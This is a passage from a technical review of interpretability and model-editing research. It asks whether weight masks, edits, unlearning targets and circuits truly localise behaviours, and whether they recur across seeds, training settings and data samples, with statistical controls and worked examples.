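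Edits to the retrieval layers were also harder to undo. When Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, models edited where causal tracing pointed recovered as much as 63% of the facts about the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited in the retrieval layers. They agree with Hase about causal tracing, which often did no better than training the whole network. The advantage of the retrieval layers was small when the task was to change the facts about every athlete in a sport at once.

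Other studies plant facts in known weights so that they don't have to search for them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two language models facts about invented authors while letting only a random 10% of the MLP neurons' output vectors change. They then tried to remove the facts by training either those vectors or a different random 10%. Targeting the true location made no significant difference in any of sixteen comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention.

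In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from knowing the location. They planted personal details of invented people in random sets of weights, each 5% of those eligible, while the rest of the network continued to learn from ordinary text. Three existing unlearning methods changed the weights holding these details hardly more than any others. But a simple method given the location of those weights removed email addresses about as well as the best of the three and did less damage to general ability. Fewer of the addresses also resurfaced after further training.

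That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the informed method also used a different training objective. Using the same objective with a random mask of equal size would isolate it. The informed method's advantage also varied with the data. For phone and driver's licence numbers, one existing method resisted resurfacing equally well.

These studies suggest that editing many different parts of a model can change its output, but that fewer of those parts are suitable for removing the information permanently. Lee's team measured the models during unlearning, whereas Guo and Boglioni also tried to recover the facts.

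Someone who knows exactly where a fact is stored may still not know the best place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts through one of two sets of parameters and could identify which set they had used, scoring 0.98 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Yet the set that stored the fact was the better one to train for unlearning in only 17 of 36 cases. Training LoRA parameters was better in 35 of the 36, so the best intervention depended very little on where the fact was stored.

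### Copying an old change or writing a new one

These editing results do not directly contradict evidence from transplants. ROME calculates a new weight change that forces the desired answer, and unlearning methods find one by training. A transplant copies a change that fine-tuning already made. In the model with 10,000 weights, new training can put the whole task into any 100 of them, but a transplant of 100 weights from the ordinary fine-tuned model recovers only 1%.

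Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how much this can matter. They started from an existing method for making a model's answers more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. The vector is based on the average difference between the head's activations for truthful and untruthful answers. With these vectors, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random heads, which often had no noticeable effect.

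The researchers then trained the edits instead of computing them from averages. Random sets of 16 heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five were individually as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads' original advantage may have come from using the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edits.

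Many merging methods combine copying the expert's weights with creating new ones. Layer swapping comes close to pure copying. A learned mask can only keep or discard changes that fine-tuning made, but learning which to keep is itself a kind of training. Multipliers and further training allow still more freedom. A merged model's success is weaker evidence about the expert when the method has more freedom to adjust the weights to make the model work.

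### Controls for a merging study

A convincing study would compare the merge with several alternatives built from the same experts. Let m be the mask that supposedly locates expert A's skill, τ_A its task vector, and R the total of the other experts' weight changes in the merge:

| Version | Weights | Result on A's task if m is the location |
|---|---|---|
| Original merge | θ₀ + m ⊙ τ_A + R | Strong |
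| Random mask r | θ₀ + c(r ⊙ τ_A) + R | Much weaker |
| Complement of the mask | θ₀ + (1 − m) ⊙ τ_A + R | Weak |
| A's changes reset | θ₀ + R | Weak |

The random mask should contain as many weights as m in each layer and each type of matrix. Otherwise m might do better only because it favours the middle layers, say. It should also move the weights equally far, which means setting

c = ‖m ⊙ τ_A‖ / ‖r ⊙ τ_A‖

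Suppose m covers 1% of the weights but accounts for 25% of the task vector's squared length. A random 1% would account for about 1%, so c is 5. Preserving the expected effect of the full task vector would instead require a multiplier of 100, and Deng's results suggest that the best value may lie in between. A fairer comparison would also try several multipliers on held-out data and report the best. It would also use more than one random mask. With 19, m would beat them all by luck only 1 time in 20.

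The complement of m tests whether the rest of A's changes would also work. It usually contains far more weights than m, so its success would show that m is unnecessary but not that an equally small alternative exists. To check for one, researchers could repeat the search for a mask of the same size with every weight in m excluded.

The last row tests whether the other experts already supply the skill. If the merge still performs well with all of A's changes reset, its success gives no information about m. The researchers should also run the tests with R set to zero, which removes the other experts. The complement then becomes the reset test for expert A alone.

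Every version also needs testing on unrelated tasks, including some that no expert trained on. If a mask for mathematics also raises scores on history questions, it may only be making the model answer in the format the benchmarks require. If the random masks lower history scores as much as mathematics scores, they may be doing worse because they disrupt the whole network rather than because they missed the weights for mathematics.

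## Whether the same components are found again after retraining

A mask could pass all these controls and still describe only the trained model it came from. Another run on the same task might produce an equally good model that relies on different weights. There are four kinds of stability to test, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

| Stability across… | What changes | What stays the same |
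|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | Random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples | Base model, task, settings and locating method |
| Training settings | Learning rate, optimiser or training objective | Base model, task and locating method |
| Data samples | The examples used to locate the component | The trained model and the locating method |
| Locating methods | How the researcher searches | The trained model |

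Only new seeds and new settings require retraining. Finding a component twice in one finished model can't show whether another model would have it.

A comparison across seeds should also check that both runs learned the task equally well, because a run that failed to learn it can be expected to have different weights. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy varied a lot across five seeds on some tasks. On COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, the variance was 12.8, a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

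### Measures of agreement and their chance levels

For two masks, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity, but its chance level depends heavily on the size of the masks. If each mask covers a random share q of the weights, a share q² is in both and 2q − q² is in at least one, so the expected Jaccard similarity is about q/(2 − q):

| Share of weights in each mask | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
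| Expected Jaccard similarity | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.3 is far above chance for masks that each select 1% of the weights, but slightly below chance for masks that each select 50%. The similarity also falls when one mask is larger than the other, even if the larger one contains nearly all of the smaller. For example, if a component of 100 weights shares 93 of them with a component of 169 weights, their similarity is only 0.53.

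Cosine similarity compares whole weight updates and is close to zero for unrelated updates in a large network. If two updates of equal length have one part in common and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is the common part's share of each update's squared length, so a cosine of 0.2 would mean a share of about a fifth.

When a method ranks components, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

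ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The set of selected components can change even when their ranking is very stable. *MechSparse* (2026) describes a method that uses causal effects to choose which heads and MLPs to fine-tune. Scores from two seeds had a Pearson correlation of 0.999, yet the selected heads had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.56, because many heads near the cut-off had almost the same score. The selected MLPs hardly changed, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.97.

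### Two seeds, one function, different weights

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned three CLIP-type models on satellite images and on textures, with three seeds for each combination. They measured how fine-tuning changed the similarity between each sample image and each class name. Across seeds, these functional changes had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with only 0.14 to 0.24 for the weight updates. The functional measure averaged 0.23 when one model learned two different tasks, so high functional agreement isn't automatic.

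In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on written solutions to mathematics problems and found that changing the seed altered the weights far more than changing the training objective did. Two seeds with the same objective gave weight updates with a cosine similarity of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. When the seed was the same, training on all the solutions and training on only the correct ones gave almost identical updates, with a cosine similarity of 0.996.

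The two seeds still produced functionally similar models. The loss at the midpoint between their weights was only 0.004 higher, so there was essentially no barrier. Two runs can merge almost perfectly while sharing little of their weight changes, which matters for Khan and colleagues' proposal to merge models from different training runs and look for the parameters they share.

The largest comparison of seeds has 15 runs. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, fine-tuned a model that processes video, sound and text so that it could predict brain activity in people watching television. They compared all 105 pairs of runs at successive points in the network:

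| What they compared | Average agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Change in one module's output | 0.151 |
| Change in the residual stream after one layer | 0.355 |
| After 16 layers | 0.595 |
| At the layer used for prediction | 0.860 |
| Change in the predicted brain activity | 0.934 |

Agreement between runs rose to between 0.43 and 0.54 by the eighth layer. If each layer added the same small signal plus fresh random noise, agreement would rise simply because the noise averaged out, but a model of that process, fitted to the first layer, predicted 0.82 to 0.87 by the eighth. The runs seem to reach a similar result in somewhat different ways, and they converge over many layers.

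### How LoRA scatters the weight changes

All three studies used LoRA, which is responsible for much of the disagreement between weights. LoRA writes the update to a matrix as

ΔW = BA

where A has only r rows and B only r columns. In Ying's main experiment r was 16. In the standard version, A starts with random values and B with zeros, so a new seed means a new A. Every row of ΔW is a combination of the rows of A, which confines the update to input patterns that a random draw chose before training began.

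The first step of training shows what this does. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix and η the learning rate. A doesn't move at first, because its own gradient is zero while B is zero. Plain gradient descent on B then gives

ΔW = −η G AᵀA

A full fine-tuning step would change the weights by −ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient. Suppose G consists mainly of one direction, uvᵀ, with output vector u and input pattern v. The LoRA update is then −ηu(vᵀAᵀA), where A is LoRA's randomly initialized matrix. This update keeps u but replaces v with AᵀAv, which depends on A. For two random choices of A, the expected cosine between the updates is roughly the LoRA rank r divided by the number of inputs. With r = 16 and 2,000 inputs, it is about 0.008 for any task.

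Nikolich and colleagues found this pattern after full training runs. Across seeds, the strongest output directions had a cosine of 0.99 and the strongest input directions only 0.07. When methods shared a seed, most had input directions that agreed almost perfectly and output directions that often agreed less well. The input directions agreed mainly because the methods had started from the same A, so a researcher using only one seed would have wrongly concluded that the input side was the stable part. The cosine between seeds also rose with the learning rate, as expected if larger steps moved A further from its random start.

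A small network shows why such different updates can do the same job. It outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and the task is to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Suppose that A stays fixed at (1, 0) in one LoRA run and (0, 1) in another:

| | Change in (w₁, w₂) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| LoRA, A = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
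| LoRA, A = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two LoRA runs | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

The two LoRA runs change different weights, so their updates have a cosine similarity of zero, yet both runs and their average solve the task. Both input features carry the same information during training, so the model can solve the task using either weight. The runs' outputs differ only on inputs such as (1, 0), which the task never includes.

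A task vector from LoRA is a poor guide to where ordinary training would put a behaviour. Someone who locates the important weights in a single LoRA run may partly be locating the random initial values of the matrix A. Using the same A in every run would make the updates look more alike, but it would also hide their dependence on those values.

### Full fine-tuning from a common base

Full fine-tuning has no random matrix A. The existing weights are the same at the start of every run, and the seed mainly affects things like data order. Runs should therefore agree more, and they do somewhat.

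In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the same model twice with DPO, using different seeds, and compared which weights changed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. These overlaps correspond to Jaccard similarities of about 0.43 and 0.22. The overlap also exceeded chance when they varied the training data or the algorithm.

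This agreement is real, but it only measures which weights changed, without showing whether they matter or whether they rose or fell. The comparison is almost useless for supervised fine-tuning, which changed 85 to 94% of the weights in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. Two random masks of that size would already have a Jaccard similarity of 0.74 to 0.89.

Rounding could account for part of the overlap. The models stored their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. A weight near 0.1 has to move by roughly 0.0002 before its stored value changes, while a weight near 0.01 needs to move by only about 0.00003. Both runs started from the same weights, so the same small weights would be the easiest to change in each. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found this problem in a first set of experiments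 with bf16 weights, where 77 to 98% of the weights never changed.

Altaf then fully fine-tuned two small language models with 32-bit weights and repeated several runs with both a new seed and a new sample of the data. For each weight matrix, Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions from each run. The overlap between original and repeated runs was 0.26 to 0.51, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.02 to 0.04. In one of the models, runs on different kinds of data overlapped by only 0.12 to 0.13. So the main output directions partly return after retraining, and they depend on the kind of training data.

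Stable directions don't necessarily carry the behaviour the researcher cares about. Altaf also trained a model by DPO on preference data in which a random half of the labels were swapped, leaving no preference to learn. The updates had the same directions as those from training on the real labels. This was one model and a fairly weak preference signal, but it suggests that a direction can be stable because this kind of training always produces it, even when the model has learned nothing from the labels. Studies of stability need a control run without the behaviour, just as studies of masks need random masks.

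### Changing the training settings

The learning rate affects an update's direction as well as its size. In Nikolich's experiments, a tenfold increase in the learning rate made the update only about three times as long, and the cosine between the two updates was about 0.55. The cosine would have been 1 if the higher rate had only moved the model further in the same direction. A located component may therefore depend partly on how the model was trained, as the difference between SGD and AdamW in the grafting experiments also suggests.

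Changing the algorithm had a larger effect. The update from online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own solutions, had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with the update from supervised fine-tuning. Both runs used the same seed, so LoRA's random matrix can't explain the difference. But the two models also behaved differently. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 94.0% to 87.6%, while online reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 93.7%. A fair test of stability would compare methods that produce similar behaviour, which is harder to arrange than a change of seed.

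### A ranking made before fine-tuning

A recent result from Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) looks much more encouraging. *Beyond Static Interpretability* ranked the components of the language model Mistral-7B by their importance to a task. The rank correlation for the top 50 components was at least 0.83 whether four sources of randomness were varied separately or all at once, and it was 1.00 when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

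But the method makes its ranking before fine-tuning. It first trains the base model briefly on 1% of the data, with 1% of the usual learning rate, which gives a tiny weight change Δθ. It then estimates what a component's effect will be after full training:

E_final ≈ E_base + ½ [S(θ₀) + S(θ₀ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

E_base is the component's effect in the base model, and S is how fast that effect changes as the weights move. K scales the tiny change up to the size of a full fine-tuning run, and the team averages the results for ten values of K. The calculation doesn't use the finished model's weights, so changing the final fine-tuning seed can't change the ranking, which guarantees the correlation of 1.00.

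The other tests, which varied the 1% sample, the seed of the brief training run and the values of K, are more informative. The ranking held up well, which is good evidence that the predicted ranking is stable across data samples, but not that the ranking in a fully trained model is. When the team ranked components in a fully fine-tuned model, the predicted top 50 contained 28 to 36% of the actual top 50. This is far above chance, since the model has more than 2,000 components and two random sets of 50 would share about one at most. Still, most of the components that the method reliably selects are not among the most important ones in the trained model.

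Ranking components in the base model gave a lower overlap of 18 to 24%. Fine-tuning can evidently change which components matter, although Prakash and colleagues found that the same heads performed the same function before and after arithmetic training. Testing stability across seeds would require fine-tuning the model fully at least twice and ranking the components in each finished model.

### Circuits found from activations

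Researchers who study activations face similar questions about circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour even when all activations outside it are replaced with those from a different prompt. Its faithfulness has the same form as the transplant score. It is 1 if the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if the preference is no stronger than when every component's activations are replaced.

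Circuits found with different random seeds often overlap far more than chance would predict. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) introduces a training method that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections. Across three seeds, the circuits' connections had median Jaccard similarities of 0.53 to 0.83 on four tasks, 45 to 243 times the chance level. Around nine tenths of the smaller circuit was usually inside the larger one. Because the training concentrates the behaviour, these circuits may be more stable than those in ordinary models.

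High overlap and high faithfulness can both be misleading, however. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using arithmetic problems, questions about which object is in which box, or an equal mixture of both:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
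|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither circuit works on the other task, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. Yet the mixture produced one circuit that works on both. Of its connections, 28% came from both original circuits, 15% only from the arithmetic one and 55% only from the boxes one. A researcher couldn't tell from the faithfulness scores that this circuit combined two mechanisms.

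A circuit found from a mixture of tasks could look perfectly stable, because new samples from the same mixture would probably lead back to the same combined circuit. Stability across samples would then reflect the mixture as much as the model. A mask learned from a benchmark with several kinds of question could likewise combine several separate skills.

Even a single task can involve more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, complexity or subject of their tasks and compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. Only 43 pairs had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. The median Jaccard similarity between circuits was 0.54 when both transferred and 0.55 when only one did, so overlap did not distinguish these two cases. The median was somewhat lower, at 0.45, when neither transferred.

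### Which units come back

Individual weights are the least stable unit, at least with LoRA. There is less evidence about neurons. The CASS experiments used a single seed, and *Weight Patching* studied one released model of each size, so neither can show whether the same neurons would be found after retraining.

The sets of heads found with different seeds often share a stable core, while the other heads vary. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), five seeds gave identical sets of heads when the arrangement of evidence in the prompt followed a fixed rule. With random arrangements, three of the seeds gave sets of eight, seven and six heads. Five heads were in all three sets, although the lowest Jaccard similarity between any two of these sets was 0.56. A researcher could reasonably trust those five heads more than the rest, so listing the heads found in every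 run would be more useful than reporting an average overlap.

Larger units are easier to find again, partly because there are fewer of them, which makes chance overlap more likely. If two methods each pick 10 of 32 layers at random, the expected Jaccard similarity is about 0.19. Whole MLPs were much more stable than heads in the MechSparse test, but there are also far fewer of them. A similar trade-off affects sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of learned features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93% of features matched across seeds when the autoencoder had only 15 of them, compared with about 30% for large autoencoders. However, the smaller set gives a much coarser description of the model.

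The combined output of the components seems to be more stable than the list of components. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds a vector for changing a model's behaviour by averaging the output directions of the features in a circuit. With a new sample of examples, the circuit's connections had a Jaccard similarity to the original of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Sycophancy had the less stable circuit but the more stable vector, probably because many combinations of features have nearly the same average.

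Output directions were also the most consistently recovered part of the weight updates, but they are only part of what a module does. The 0.99 agreement in Nikolich's study covers only the strongest direction in each matrix, whereas Ying compared everything that a module adds on real inputs and found agreement of 0.15. The studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the gap, but the figures could also be compatible. Two modules could write along the same direction but respond to different tokens, or push the residual stream in opposite ways. If so, retraining would reproduce the directions the network can write along, but the weights that determine when it does so would vary from run to run.

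For masks, there is a more direct test than overlap. A researcher could fine-tune the same base model twice, giving task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, find a mask m₁ in the first run, and apply it to the second:

θ₀ + m₁ ⊙ τ₂

If this network performs about as well as one with the second run's own mask, and much better than one with a random mask of the same size, then m₁ marks a location useful in both runs. This could happen even if the two masks overlap little, because each model may have several sets of weights that are sufficient. In the toy LoRA example, the test fails completely because the first run's mask keeps only w₁ and the second run changed only w₂.
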